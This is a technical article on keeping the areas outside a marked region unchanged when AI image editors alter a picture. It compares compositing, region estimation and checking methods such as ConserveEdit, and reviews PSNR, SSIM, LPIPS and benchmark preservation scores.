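| X-Planner | UltraEdit | COMPIE-Eval, 550 pictures | Error 12.9% → 11.9% | 66.5 → 70.6 |
| CannyEdit | FLUX.1-dev | RICE-Bench, 30 additions | 88.7 | 28.1 |

Each test uses its own scores, so only figures within the same row are comparable. Higher is better in the rows with plain preservation scores from EdiVal-Bench and RICE-Bench. X-Planner's error covers the whole picture, including the requested edit. On the RICE-Bench additions, CannyEdit preserved less than KV-Edit but made better edits. KV-Edit scored 93.9 for preservation but only 17.3 for edit success.

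Even in tests run by each method's own developers, the gains in preservation are modest. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 with SR-Edit still had about three times the typical background error that FLUX.1-Fill had on PIE-Bench when given a mask. The base models differ and the two tests did not use exactly the same edits, but a gap this large suggests that an estimated region is a poor substitute for a reliable mask.

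### When the estimated region is wrong

A region that is too large leaves parts of the picture that should stay the same unprotected. In the CannyEdit tests, marking the region with a single point gave a preservation score of 70.2 without refinement and 87.5 when the software outlined the new object partway through. With a rough oval, the score was 84.1 without refinement and 88.7 with it. The edits scored slightly higher without refinement, probably because the model had a larger area to change.

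If the region is too small, things that should change are protected. When Wang and colleagues asked SR-Edit to replace a wooden cabin with a camping tent, it produced a mixture of the two. In another picture, it left a dark patch in the upper right corner when asked for an autumn forest. Liu and colleagues describe a mask that covers a boat but not its reflection, so removing the boat leaves the reflection on the lake. Task-Aware Localization could have the same problem when recolouring a vase on a polished counter, because it keeps only the largest connected piece of the region, and a separate reflection may keep its old colour.

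An early mistake in estimating the region can spoil the whole edit if the software never corrects it. When Wang and colleagues ran SR-Edit with only one estimate of the region, the automatic judge's score for the finished pictures was 3.60, lower than the 3.84 that Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 scored without SR-Edit. With two estimates, the score was 3.94.

Enforcing even an accurate region doesn't help when the editor has moved everything else. Qwen-Image-Edit sometimes changes the viewpoint, and He and colleagues found that forcing parts of such a picture back into their old places made it look like two photographs stitched together. KV-Edit, which keeps the area outside the mask fixed throughout generation, cut off part of a person in one picture and left a partial second cat in another. *CannyEdit* reports that such flaws are more likely when the mask is imprecise.

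### What each method guarantees

In the table, "weights" means the user must be able to run the model and change how it generates pictures. None of the methods that work in latent space guarantees that pixels outside the marked area stay identical.

| Method | Guarantee for outside pixels | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending in pixels | Practically the original pixels after the final blend | Weights of a model that works on pixels, and a mask | Visible seam |
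| Latent blending through the last step | Original latent cells, but not original pixels | Weights and a mask | Faint redraw, spill at the mask's edge |
| Latent blending with a retrained decoder | A closer match, but not an exact one | Weights, a mask and extra training for each picture | Small remaining differences |
| Inpainting-trained model | None, though training encourages preservation | An interface that accepts a mask | Artefacts, or a new object of the wrong shape |
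| Task-Aware Localization | None after the last blend at step 15 | Weights | Stitched look after a change of viewpoint |
| SR-Edit | None, only a pull towards the original | Weights | Mixture of old and new objects |
| X-Planner | Whatever the chosen editor guarantees | X-Planner's weights and an editor that accepts a region | Mask that covers too much or too little |
| CannyEdit | None, only guidance from edges | Weights and a mask or point | Changes to the background when the region is too rough |

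## Restoring the original pixels after the edit

*Compositing* pastes the marked area of the edited picture into the original. It needs only those two pictures and a mask, so it works with any editor that returns a picture, including a closed service.

For every pixel, the software calculates

$$\text{output} = m \cdot \text{edited} + (1-m) \cdot \text{original}$$

This applies the latent-blending formula to the finished pixels, so no decoder can alter them afterwards. The mask value $m$ is again 1 in the area to edit and 0 elsewhere, except on a *feathered* edge, where it changes gradually between the two.

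Three pixels from the kitchen picture serve as an example. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the model has darkened the vase pixel from 180 to 60, redrawn the counter pixel at 148 instead of 140, and replaced the cup pixel, at 200, with bare counter at 100.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{vase } (m=1): &\quad 1 \times 60 + 0 \times 180 = 60\\
\text{edge } (m=0.25): &\quad 0.25 \times 148 + 0.75 \times 140 = 142\\
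\text{cup } (m=0): &\quad 0 \times 100 + 1 \times 200 = 200
\end{aligned}$$

The cup is restored to its exact original brightness. The edge pixel ends up 2 levels too bright, so exact restoration is guaranteed only where $m$ is exactly 0. If the feathering extends 8 pixels beyond the marked square, 6,656 pixels outside the square lose that guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on how the user saves the result. PNG files store every pixel value exactly, but ordinary JPEG compression changes values throughout the picture. In OpenAI's image tools, the compression setting applies to JPEG and WebP output but not to PNG.

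### "Change only X" and pixel-identical regions

For ordinary edits, OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* recommends writing "change only X" and listing the details to preserve. For precise local edits, the list should also include saturation, contrast, camera angle and surrounding objects. But if a region must stay pixel-identical, OpenAI tells developers to composite the approved edit into the original "instead of relying on prompting alone".

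A good prompt makes it more likely that the model draws the cup and leaves the vase in place, so the software has a better picture to paste from. Compositing restores the original pixels outside the marked area whatever the model draws. The guide covers GPT Image 2.5, not the newer version 2.6. OpenAI introduced version 2.5 on September 8, 2026, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.

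### Pasting the edit back

The original and edited pictures must have the same dimensions before the software can combine them. GPT Image 2.5 can return only pictures whose width and height are multiples of 16, with no side longer than 3,840 pixels. It therefore can't return a 1920×1080 photograph at its original size, because 1,080 is not a multiple of 16. One solution is to add 4 rows of pixels at the top and 4 at the bottom, request 1920×1088, and crop the extra rows afterwards.

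When resizing is unavoidable, it is better to resize the edited picture than the original. Jiang and colleagues enlarged 512×512 photographs to 1024×1024 for editing, then shrank the results back. The resizing alone caused a typical error of about 0.35% of the brightness range, or just under one level out of 255, which is too small to see but means the pixels no longer match the original.

Next, the user should check whether the scene has shifted, for example by switching quickly between the original and the edited picture. If everything has moved 3 pixels to the right, moving the edited picture 3 pixels to the left corrects it. *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement* (2026) handles uneven shifts with *optical flow*, an estimate of how each part of the picture has moved. Software can use this estimate to warp the edited picture so that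 it lines up with the original. Realigning the picture can't recover anything that the editor cropped out or failed to draw.

The next step after alignment is to match the colours. If the untouched counter is 6 levels brighter in the edited picture, the vase is probably too bright as well, and subtracting 6 from the whole edited picture before pasting helps the vase match. The median difference over many pixels outside the marked area is safer to use than the average, because a missing cup would distort the average. *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination* works in the other direction, giving the original photograph the colours of the edited picture. It also uses only adjustments that apply to the whole picture, since local ones could copy colours from objects that the model invented.

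The mask may also need converting. OpenAI uses full transparency to mark where to edit, so a transparency file with values $a$ from 0 to 255 becomes $m = 1 - a/255$. Without this conversion, the output would keep the old vase and take everything else, including the empty counter, from the edited picture.

A soft edge hides small differences in colour, but blurring the mask to create one can extend the edit outside the marked area. Suppose a row of mask values is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the software blurs it by averaging each value with its two neighbours. The row becomes 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1, so the third pixel, which was outside the marked area, is no longer fully protected. *MaskFlow* treats every pixel where the blurred mask is above zero as editable. Jiang and colleagues multiply the blurred mask by the original one, which sets the third value back to 0 and keeps the whole transition inside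 the marked area.

After pasting, the user should save the picture, open the saved file and subtract the original from it. The difference should be exactly 0 wherever $m$ is 0. Checking the saved file also detects changes caused by compression and colour conversion during saving.

### Seams, cut-off shadows and half-objects

Pasting can leave visible flaws even when every pixel outside the marked area is correct. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026), a paper on pasting objects into pictures to train detection software, lists mismatched lighting, inconsistent shadows and abrupt colour changes at the boundary.

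If the user removes the vase and its shadow extends 60 pixels beyond the marked square, the model may correctly remove the whole shadow. Compositing then restores those 60 pixels, leaving part of the shadow on the counter without the vase.

Restoring the original pixels can also cut off part of an object. Suppose the vase is 120 pixels wide and stands 40 pixels from the right edge of the marked square. If the model redraws it 60 pixels further right, 20 pixels of the new vase fall outside the square. The software replaces them with the original pixels of the counter, which removes a sixth of the vase. Jiang and colleagues show similar results from Qwen-Image-Edit, including a clipped hat and a tiled floor that stops at the edge of the permitted region.

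They also measured how much more sharply brightness changed along the boundary than in the original. The median was 0.073 for pasted Qwen-Image-Edit results and 0.0009 for correct reference pictures pasted in the same way. Although the reference pictures came from a different part of MagicBrush, the gap is about eightyfold. Seams appear to be a normal result of compositing the output of an editor that redraws the whole picture.

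#### Ways to hide a seam

The cut can curve away from the edge of the marked area. *SeamEdit* (2026), a method for editing large pictures in overlapping pieces, gives each pixel in an overlap a penalty, which is high where the two versions differ in colour or where the cut would cross a strong edge in the picture. It then finds the curved path with the lowest total penalty. In the kitchen, such a path could run through plain counter and avoid the vase, but it would have to stay inside the marked square to keep the outside area identical.

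*Poisson blending* changes the pasted colours instead. It tries to keep the differences between neighbouring edited pixels while making the patch match the original at its border. Suppose a row of four edited pixels lies between two border pixels, and the edited picture is 10 levels too bright at the left border and correct at the right one. The software darkens the four pixels by 8, 6, 4 and 2 levels, which removes the step in brightness at the left border.

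Poisson blending also alters pixels that may have been right. *PixPerfect* (2025) reports that it often spreads unnatural hues through the edit and can't repair mismatched textures or shapes. *PixPerfect* proposes a trained network as a replacement, so its comparison may be biased, but these limits follow from the method itself, which can even out a border but can't redraw the missing side of a vase.

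#### Marking a zone for shadows

A larger permitted region avoids some of these flaws. *PromptPack* (Zalewski, Munir and colleagues, 2026) lets the user label areas "Modify", "Permit" or "Keep". In the kitchen, the vase would be Modify, the counter under its shadow Permit and the cup Keep. The model changes only the Modify area in the early steps, but the edit can grow into the Permit area in later steps. After decoding, the software pastes the original pixels back outside the final region.

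The researchers added this to three editors, including FLUX.1 Kontext, and reduced the error in protected areas to near zero, which is unsurprising given the pasting step. Their user study is better evidence of whether the pictures look good. People preferred PromptPack to unmodified FlowEdit with FLUX in 87% of comparisons. They also preferred it to the other two unmodified editors, but the preference was statistically significant for only one of those two.

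PromptPack requires access to the model's internal calculations. Someone using a closed service can still extend the pasting mask over the shadow by hand, as long as the extra area doesn't include the cup.

### A composite hides an erasure

The cup in the composite comes from the original photograph, so its presence doesn't show that the model drew it. The composite would look the same outside the marked area whether the editor always erased the cup or never did.

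Compositing removes the evidence of how much a model changed outside the mask. Jiang and colleagues measured a typical error there of about 1.7% in FLUX.1-Fill's raw output, far less than in Qwen-Image-Edit's, but after compositing both errors were exactly zero.

Anyone testing the editor therefore needs to save the raw output before resizing, alignment or pasting, along with the original and the mask. The test should use the raw output, even though the composite is the picture to use afterward. Sometimes the composite also reveals an erasure. For example, if the mask covers half the cup and the model removes all of it, the composite contains half a cup.

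### Agent Banana

Agent Banana builds pasting into a larger editing system. A language model acting as planner splits the user's request into steps, and a language model acting as executor chooses tools to carry them out. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for both roles and included Nano Banana Pro among the tools.

For each step, the software locates the target with a mask and cuts a patch around it from the full-size picture. The image model edits only that patch, and the software blends it back with a soft edge. GPT-5-mini then checks the result, and the system can try again or return to an earlier version. Cropping also preserves detail, because a 1,000×1,000-pixel patch can go to the model at full size even when the whole photograph would have to shrink.

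Only the pixels outside the patch are protected. If the vase's patch includes the cup, the image model can still erase the cup, and a language model has to detect the error. But a small patch may leave out the window that lights the vase or the mirror that reflects it, so the image model would edit the vase without that context.

Ye and colleagues compared the system with Nano Banana Pro used alone on their three-edit sessions. With the system, the score for leaving other objects unchanged rose only from 0.861 to 0.871 out of 1, while the score for following instructions fell from 0.911 to 0.849. Structural similarity of the background (1 means identical) improved more, from 0.72 to 0.84. The system therefore seems to add much more protection for texture than for objects, though Nano Banana Pro already did well with objects.

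Despite the pasting, Agent Banana had a background error of 3.8%, perhaps because the measure can include redrawn pixels inside the patches. ICEdit, an older editor, had an error of 3.5% but scored only 0.595 for following instructions.

The system also depends on a capable language model. When Ye and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the smaller Qwen-3-8B, the smaller model often produced tool settings that the software couldn't read, and the edits stopped partway.

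### ConserveEdit

ConserveEdit, which Jiang and colleagues published in November 2026, adds checks to compositing and can reject an edit altogether. It works as follows:

1. Before editing, the software records the requested change, the region where changes may occur, and the content to protect, such as a face or a sign. Each protected item has a limit on how much it may change.
2. The editor produces up to four candidates from different seeds, and the software pastes each one into the current picture through the mask.
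3. Each composite must pass three tests. Protected content must stay within its limits compared with the original photograph, the requested change must have made progress, and the picture must meet a minimum quality.
4. If at least one candidate passes, the software keeps the one with the most progress. Otherwise it discards them all and makes a repair. It can remove a protected item from the permitted region, widen the region by a pixel or try new seeds.
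5. It stops when the edit passes or the allowance runs out, which was eight editor runs in the main experiment. If nothing has passed, the user gets the original back.

ConserveEdit compares each round of editing with the original image, so a protected sign can change by no more than 2% in total. If each round were compared with the previous version instead, the same 2% limit could let the sign change by 20% over ten rounds.

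The three tests are separate because, in a combined score, a good result on one can offset a bad result on another. Suppose the score is progress minus damage, and the damage limit is 0.02. A candidate with progress of 0.50 and damage of 0.10 scores 0.40, so the software would accept it despite five times the permitted damage. Multiplying damage by 10 fixes that case, but then a candidate with progress of 0.10 and damage of 0.015 scores −0.05, so the software would reject an edit that should pass. Jiang and colleagues prove that no fixed weight gives the same decisions as separate tests.

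#### Results with Qwen-Image-Edit

The main experiment used all 1,053 test edits in MagicBrush at 512×512 pixels, with human-drawn masks. It used an image-recognition network to measure each result's similarity to the correct picture, where 1 is a perfect match. The instruction score measures whether the picture changed in the direction the text describes, and higher is better.

| Method | Outside pixels | Similarity to correct picture | Instruction score | Returned unedited | Editor runs |
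|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | Changed | 0.666 | 0.058 | 0% | 1 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, composited | Identical | 0.853 | 0.069 | 0% | 1 |
| FLUX.1-Fill, composited | Identical | 0.870 | 0.064 | 0% | 1 |
| Composited, best combined score | Identical | 0.849 | 0.083 | 12% | 6.8 |
| ConserveEdit | Identical | 0.850 | 0.081 | 13% | 6.9 |

Pasting a single result accounts for the whole gain in similarity. The additional runs improve only the instruction score, and picking the result with the best combined score improves it just as much. The similarity score also tends to be higher when less of the picture is changed, since the unedited originals score 0.868, higher than ConserveEdit.

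Many of ConserveEdit's refusals were mistakes. Its progress test rejected plausible edits, including one that set palm trees on fire as requested, and ConserveEdit returned the image unedited in 55% of removals. A stricter test for seams rejected every composite that ConserveEdit had previously accepted.

The separate tests helped when software drew the masks, which matched the human ones poorly, with an average overlap of 0.31 out of 1. Jiang and colleagues selected 90 edits with a face or text close to the permitted region. Simple compositing with automatic masks changed a protected face or piece of text in 48% of them. ConserveEdit did so in 2%, often by removing the face or text from the region before trying again. It succeeded in 53% of the edits, compared with 23% for the combined score, which returned most pictures unedited. With human masks, all the compositing methods succeeded in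 80–83% of cases, so drawing the mask carefully improved results more than adding the checks did.

#### Results with a simulated editor

Jiang and colleagues also built SimEdit, a program that imitates an editor on 96×96-pixel scenes of simple shapes. Each scene has a target object, a disk that stands for a face, and a striped block that stands for text. The program adds noise, colour shifts and small movements at rates the researchers chose, and it records which pixels should have changed.

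ConserveEdit succeeded in 61.8% of these runs, compared with 55.0% for the combined score with compositing. Its success rate was 78.2% when the estimated region overlapped the true one by at least 0.6, and 41.9% when the overlap was lower. In the 12 scenes with the worst estimated regions, every compositing method failed because the mask left out too much of the target.

When the researchers switched off the simulated noise that spoiled the rest of the scene, the checks without a mask succeeded in 89.7% of runs, compared with 60.0% for ConserveEdit. A poor mask can therefore lower the success rate when the editor already leaves the outside area alone. The real experiment had no such editor, since all 8,424 unpasted candidates from Qwen-Image-Edit exceeded the limit for background changes.

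## Measuring what changed outside the marked area

Anyone with the original photograph, the mask and the editor's raw output can measure changes outside the marked area. The result depends on choices such as how to line up the output with the original and how large a difference counts as a change. The tester should make those choices before looking at the output and publish them with the result.

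### A procedure for one picture

1. List the objects in the outside area and draw a box around each one in the original. Note anything that the edit may properly change, such as the vase's shadow.
2. Align the output with the original, and record any shift, crop or change of size.
3. Leave out a narrow band around the mark, and state its width.
4. Run a no-change control several times, with the same photograph, mark, settings and model version.
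5. Use the control runs to set a tolerance, the largest difference that counts as no change.
6. Report the share of outside pixels that exceed the tolerance, and the size of the largest connected patch of them.
7. Report separately whether each listed object survives.

Alignment removes false differences but can also hide real ones. If the whole kitchen has shifted slightly, every sharp edge produces a difference although nothing is missing. The shift is still a change, so it belongs in the report. Matching the colours helps when pasting an edit, but here it would remove the colour shift that the tester is trying to measure. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka, 2026) had image editors solve printed worksheets by drawing the answers on them, and checked each picture's size before aligning it. InstructPix2Pix returned all 2,200 of its worksheets at 512×512 pixels instead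 of 1024×1024. Resizing them without reporting it would have hidden this fault.

In the kitchen picture, excluding an 8-pixel band around the marked area removes 6,656 pixels and leaves 1,001,920 to measure. The tester can score the band separately as boundary spill.

For the control, the request might be "return this picture unchanged". Suppose that in ten such runs, 99% of the outside pixels differ from the original by 9 levels or less. The tolerance is then 9, and about 1% of pixels exceed it even when the user has asked for nothing. A percentile works better than the largest difference, because a single control run that lost the cup would push the largest difference to 100. (Such a run would also show that the editor can lose the cup without any instruction about the vase.)

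A fixed limit, such as the 15 levels that Li and Chu used, is simpler. But Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen-Image-Edit's typical error outside the marked area was about 20 levels, so a limit of 15 could count much of its output as changed. A limit taken from the control shows what the edit added to the editor's usual error.

The control can mislead if a service recognises the request and returns the uploaded file. Every difference is then zero, even if the editor would change pixels outside the mark when it draws. A trivial edit inside the mark, such as a slightly different shade for the vase, would make a better baseline.

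Testers also have to check what the control runs preserved. On two of the eleven worksheet tasks, the correct response was to draw nothing. Sugiyama and colleagues gave a small FLUX model one of these tasks with eight combinations of instructions and examples. For two of the combinations, a human rater using strict criteria checked 50 outputs and passed none, while an early version of the scoring program passed all 50. The final version rejected 94 outputs that the early one had accepted. These outputs contained no unwanted answer, but their printed lines or text had changed too much.

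If the cup disappears, the share of changed pixels rises only from about 1.0% to 1.4%. The size of the largest connected patch of changed pixels shows the loss more clearly, because the control's differences will usually be scattered specks, while the missing cup forms one patch of 3,600 pixels.

After several edits in a row, testers should still compare the result with the original photograph. *Agent Banana* warns that a background score measured against the previous turn can rise even as the picture drifts further from the original.

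### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Researchers usually summarise the difference between two pictures with one of three scores. Each score normally covers the whole picture, so testers have to restrict it to the part outside the marked area.

*PSNR*, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the average squared difference between pixels. If $\Omega$ is the outside area without the band, $N$ is its number of pixels, and $x_p$ and $y_p$ are the original and edited values at pixel $p$, then

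$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p\in\Omega}(x_p-y_p)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

For colour pictures, the average also includes all three colour values. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and higher is better. Identical pictures have an infinite PSNR, and halving the error adds about 6 dB. A typical error of 8% of the brightness range corresponds to about 22 dB, and 2% to about 34 dB.

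Suppose the editor erases the cup, changing 3,600 pixels by 100 levels each, and changes no other pixels outside the marked area. In another result, the cup is still there, but every pixel outside the marked area is 6 levels too bright.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cup erased:} &\quad \text{MSE} = \frac{3{,}600 \times 100^2}{1{,}001{,}920} \approx 35.9, \quad \text{PSNR} \approx 32.6 \text{ dB}\\
\text{uniform error:} &\quad \text{MSE} = 6^2 = 36, \quad \text{PSNR} \approx 32.6 \text{ dB}
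\end{aligned}$$

The erasure and the faint redraw both still measure 32.6 dB when the band is included, so this kind of average can't be used to distinguish them.

*SSIM*, the structural similarity index, compares small windows, often 11×11 pixels, instead of single pixels. For each window it uses the mean brightness $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which measures whether the two versions get lighter and darker in the same places:

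$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

The constants, usually $C_1 = 6.5$ and $C_2 = 58.5$ for 8-bit pictures, prevent division by values near zero. Identical windows score 1. To restrict the score to the outside area, the tester averages only the windows that lie entirely within it.

SSIM can favour the picture without the cup. An 11×11 window overlaps the cup in 4,900 positions, about 0.5% of those available. Even if all of them scored 0, the average would be about 0.995. Now suppose the cup survives but the editor adds a fine speckle, making half the pixels 6 levels brighter and half 6 levels darker. On a plain wall, the original variance is 0 and the new variance is 36, so the score is

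$$\frac{58.5}{36+58.5} \approx 0.62$$

*LPIPS*, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two pictures, adds up differences from several layers of the network:

$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l \odot (\hat{x}^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw})\right\|^2$$

Layer $l$ has $H_l \times W_l$ positions, $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$ are the network's responses scaled to equal length, and the weights $w_l$ come from people's judgements of which pictures look alike. A lower score is better. Each response depends on a wide patch of the picture, so the vase also affects responses near the mark. To prevent this, the tester can paint the marked area and the band the same grey in both pictures. The tester should then average over outside positions only, since the grey ones score 0 and would make the result look better than it is. Because LPIPS averages over positions,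 a small missing object still has little effect on the score.

The table compares the three invented results. The last row gives the PSNR inside the cup's own box.

| Measure | Cup erased | Everything 6 levels brighter | Speckle of ±6 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside PSNR | 32.6 dB | 32.6 dB | 32.6 dB |
| Outside SSIM | About 0.995 or higher | About 0.999 at the counter's brightness | About 0.62 on plain surfaces |
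| Pixels beyond a tolerance of 9 | 0.36% | 0% | 0% |
| PSNR in the cup's box | 8.1 dB | 32.6 dB | 32.6 dB |

Only the last row clearly separates the erasure from both kinds of faint redraw, and computing it requires knowing where the cup was.

Similarity scores for the whole picture also penalise the requested edit along with the damage, because both make the result differ from the original. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with sets of three results: a good edit, the original with added noise, and a new picture generated from the instruction. LPIPS rated the noisy original best every time, and a plain pixel distance, which ranks pictures much as PSNR does, rated it best in 83% of cases. Restricting the scores to the outside area removes the penalty for the requested edit, but an editor that returns the photograph untouched will still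 get a perfect score. A preservation score is therefore useful only alongside a score for whether the edit worked.

### Checking whether each object survived

A low PSNR in the cup's box shows that the pixels there changed. The cup might be missing, a different colour, or a few centimetres further along the counter. To tell these apart, a detector, a vision-language model or a person has to look for the cup.

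No published figure in the table below measures exactly this task, but the figures show roughly how far to trust each kind of check.

| Check | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, detector and segmenter | Locate the region of an edit, 100 samples | 97% correct |
| GPT-4o | Pick the edit that people rated higher | 75% agreement |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Pick the picture that people judged more consistent with the original | 60% agreement |
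| Scoring program for worksheets | Match the majority of three people, strict pass or fail | 95.5% agreement |
| Three people | Give the same strict verdict | 95.5% unanimous |

#### Detectors

An open-vocabulary detector takes a word such as "cup" and draws boxes around matching objects. The tester runs it on the original image first, because the test can't use a cup that the detector misses there. The tester then runs it on the edited image and counts the cup as preserved if its new box largely overlaps the old one.

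A detector may miss a small or partly hidden cup, causing a false report of erasure. It may also mistake a new bowl in the same place for the cup, so a real erasure goes unreported. The 97% figure comes from Li and colleagues, who used the detector Grounding DINO with a segmentation model. It covers the objects named in editing instructions, which may be easier to find than small objects in the background.

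#### Vision-language judges

A vision-language model can answer questions that a detector can't, such as whether this is still the same cup, but it judges preservation less reliably than it judges whether the edit worked. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* tested 21 judges on pairs of edited pictures, keeping only pairs on which all five human reviewers agreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 83% of the pairs about following instructions and 60% of those about consistency. GPT-4.1 scored 75% and 48%. Some smaller models fell below 25% on consistency, far worse than guessing, probably because a judge that gave both pictures the same score got no credit.

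The wording of the question matters too. With Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing an older set of instructions with more detailed ones raised agreement on consistency from 12% to 26%. One of the detailed prompts requires the judge to describe the target in both pictures before reaching a conclusion. That prompt concerns the requested edit, but the same rule suits a check for missing objects. The tester can show the judge matching crops of the counter and ask what is in each before asking whether the cup is still there.

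Testers can also measure a judge's error rate on their own photographs. They paint out an object by hand in 50 crops, leave another 50 unchanged, and count how often the judge is wrong in each group.

#### People

Human judgment is still the standard for the other checks, though people also disagree. Sugiyama and colleagues gave three raters the same 440 worksheets without telling them which editors were used. All three gave the same verdict on 95.5% of the worksheets under strict rules and 88.9% under looser ones. Worksheets are black lines on a plain page, so agreement on cluttered photographs may well be lower.

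Their scoring program also agreed with the majority of raters on 95.5% of the worksheets, but most of these were clear failures, and a program that failed everything would have agreed about 82% of the time. The published precision of 90.1% and recall of 83.1% imply that the program wrongly passed about 7 outputs and wrongly failed about 13. Some of the wrong failures were in letter-copying tasks, where the program rejected six acceptable answers because they put more red ink outside the expected place than its strict limit allowed.

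For a small test, it makes sense to sort the results with the detector and the box measurement, then have a person check every reported loss and a sample of the reported survivals. Checking only the losses would miss cases where the detector reported a cup that was no longer there.

### How benchmarks score preservation

#### BPM

Li and colleagues propose a score called BPM (Balancing Preservation Modification) to replace whole-picture measures. A language model extracts from the instruction the object to change, the object that should result, and any required change of size or position. A detector and a segmentation model then outline the object to change in the original and the resulting object in the output.

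Thirty percent of the score depends on whether the object's size and position changed as requested. The other 70% combines the success of the edit inside the region with preservation elsewhere. To measure preservation, the software excludes everything inside the object's outline before or after the edit and measures the pixel distance over the rest. It excludes both areas because, when an object moves, its old and new places should both change.

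People rated results from four older editors, including DALL·E 2 and InstructPix2Pix. For local edits, BPM ranked pairs of results the same way people did 80% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4o, 70% for whole-picture pixel distance and 68% for LPIPS.

Separating the regions barely improved the preservation score. Its agreement with people's ratings of preservation rose by 1.3 and 1.4 percentage points in two comparisons between editors and did not rise in a third. The larger overall gain must come mainly from also scoring the edit. BPM would also miss the cup, much as PSNR does, because it averages the cup's pixels with the rest of the preserved area.

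#### Edit-Compass

The Complex Paint tasks in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* resemble the marked kitchen picture because the request appears on the picture itself, as written notes, arrows, circles and crosses. The judge that scores how well the editor followed these marks is instructed to ignore changes outside the edit boxes. In another of the benchmark's prompts, the example is a user who asks for a dog and also gets a cat, which the judge should disregard.

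A separate score, Unedited Region Consistency, covers changes outside the marked area. It applies to every task except style transfer, and Complex Paint has its own prompt for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the score, from 1 to 5. An erased cup should lower it, but the published score doesn't show whether an object vanished or the colours shifted.

The overall score for ordinary tasks is a weighted geometric mean, with weights of 0.4 for following instructions, 0.4 for consistency and 0.2 for visual quality. Suppose an editor gets 5 for the edit, 5 for quality and only 2 for consistency:

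$$5^{0.4} \times 2^{0.4} \times 5^{0.2} \approx 3.5$$

A respectable overall score can therefore hide poor preservation. If consistency falls to 1, however, the overall score is also 1.

FLUX.2 Dev, by contrast, seems to have left much of the picture alone but failed to make the edits the marks indicated. Its consistency score on the complex tasks was 4.32, close to Nano Banana Pro's 4.40, but its overall score on English Complex Paint was 1.08.

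#### Image-Space Rule Discovery

Sugiyama and colleagues counted how many correct answers also left the rest of the worksheet intact. They ran five editors on the same 2,200 worksheets in June and July 2026. The tasks include marking where two lines cross, filling a named shape and copying a circled letter. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Editor | Target reached | Target reached and rest preserved | Share of successes lost |
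|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 53.0% | 48.7% | 8% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 19.0% | 13.4% | 29% |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B, online service | 17.3% | 11.5% | 34% |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B, downloaded model | 16.8% | 11.3% | 33% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 14.6% | Under 0.1% | Over 99% |

When Nano Banana Pro answered correctly, it also damaged another part of the sheet about one time in twelve. InstructPix2Pix, an older model, gave 322 correct answers, but only one passed the check for whether the rest of the sheet was preserved.

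Some of this damage may not come from redrawing. The paper also tested a system in which Gemini chose the answer and an ordinary program drew it onto the worksheet. Its rate fell from 42.5% to 35.0%, even though such a program would not need to redraw the printed lines. Presumably some answers covered lines or text that should have stayed visible, and the editors' answers may have done the same.

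The totals also include the two tasks that required no drawing. On the other nine tasks, Nano Banana Pro passed 45.1% and no other editor passed more than 3.2%. Most of the passes by Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX therefore came from leaving a worksheet unchanged.

In a separate check of 2,200 FLUX outputs, one person sorted the 2,040 strict failures by main cause. Structural damage or redrawn black lines accounted for 18% of the failures, about the same share as edits to the wrong target. Missing edits were more common, at 28%.

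### Scores for current editors

Three benchmarks from 2026 publish preservation scores for recent editors. Edit-Compass, from May, scores visual consistency from 1 to 5, and its column covers general tasks with English instructions. *GRADE* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 editors in March on academic pictures such as geometry figures and chemical structures, and scores consistency from 0 to 100. *Pixels or Code?* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presented VAO-Bench in October, with 1,573 edits to charts, diagrams, webpages and documents and a preservation score from 0 to 1. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

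| Editor | Edit-Compass, May 2026 | GRADE, March 2026 | VAO-Bench, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 4.70 | 89.5 | – |
| Nano Banana 2 | 4.54 | 86.4 | – |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | – | – | 0.890 |
| Seedream 5.0 | – | 87.5 | – |
| Seedream 4.5 | 4.36 | 55.6 | – |
| GPT-Image-2 | – | – | 0.916 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | – | 82.3 | – |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 4.39 | 45.2 | – |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 4.16 | 56.4 | – |

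Nano Banana Pro leads in both columns where it appears. Some other editors' scores vary widely with the kind of picture. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 came close to Nano Banana 2 on ordinary pictures but scored about half as much on academic ones.

*GRADE* uses different consistency rules for different tasks. In a local edit, everything that the instruction doesn't mention must stay unchanged. When the whole structure has to change, only the drawing style must match, and a few tasks require no consistency with the original. The consistency column therefore doesn't measure only damage outside the edited area. It also somewhat favors editors that change little. For example, the open editor DreamOmni scores 83.2 for consistency but 17.4 for getting the content right.

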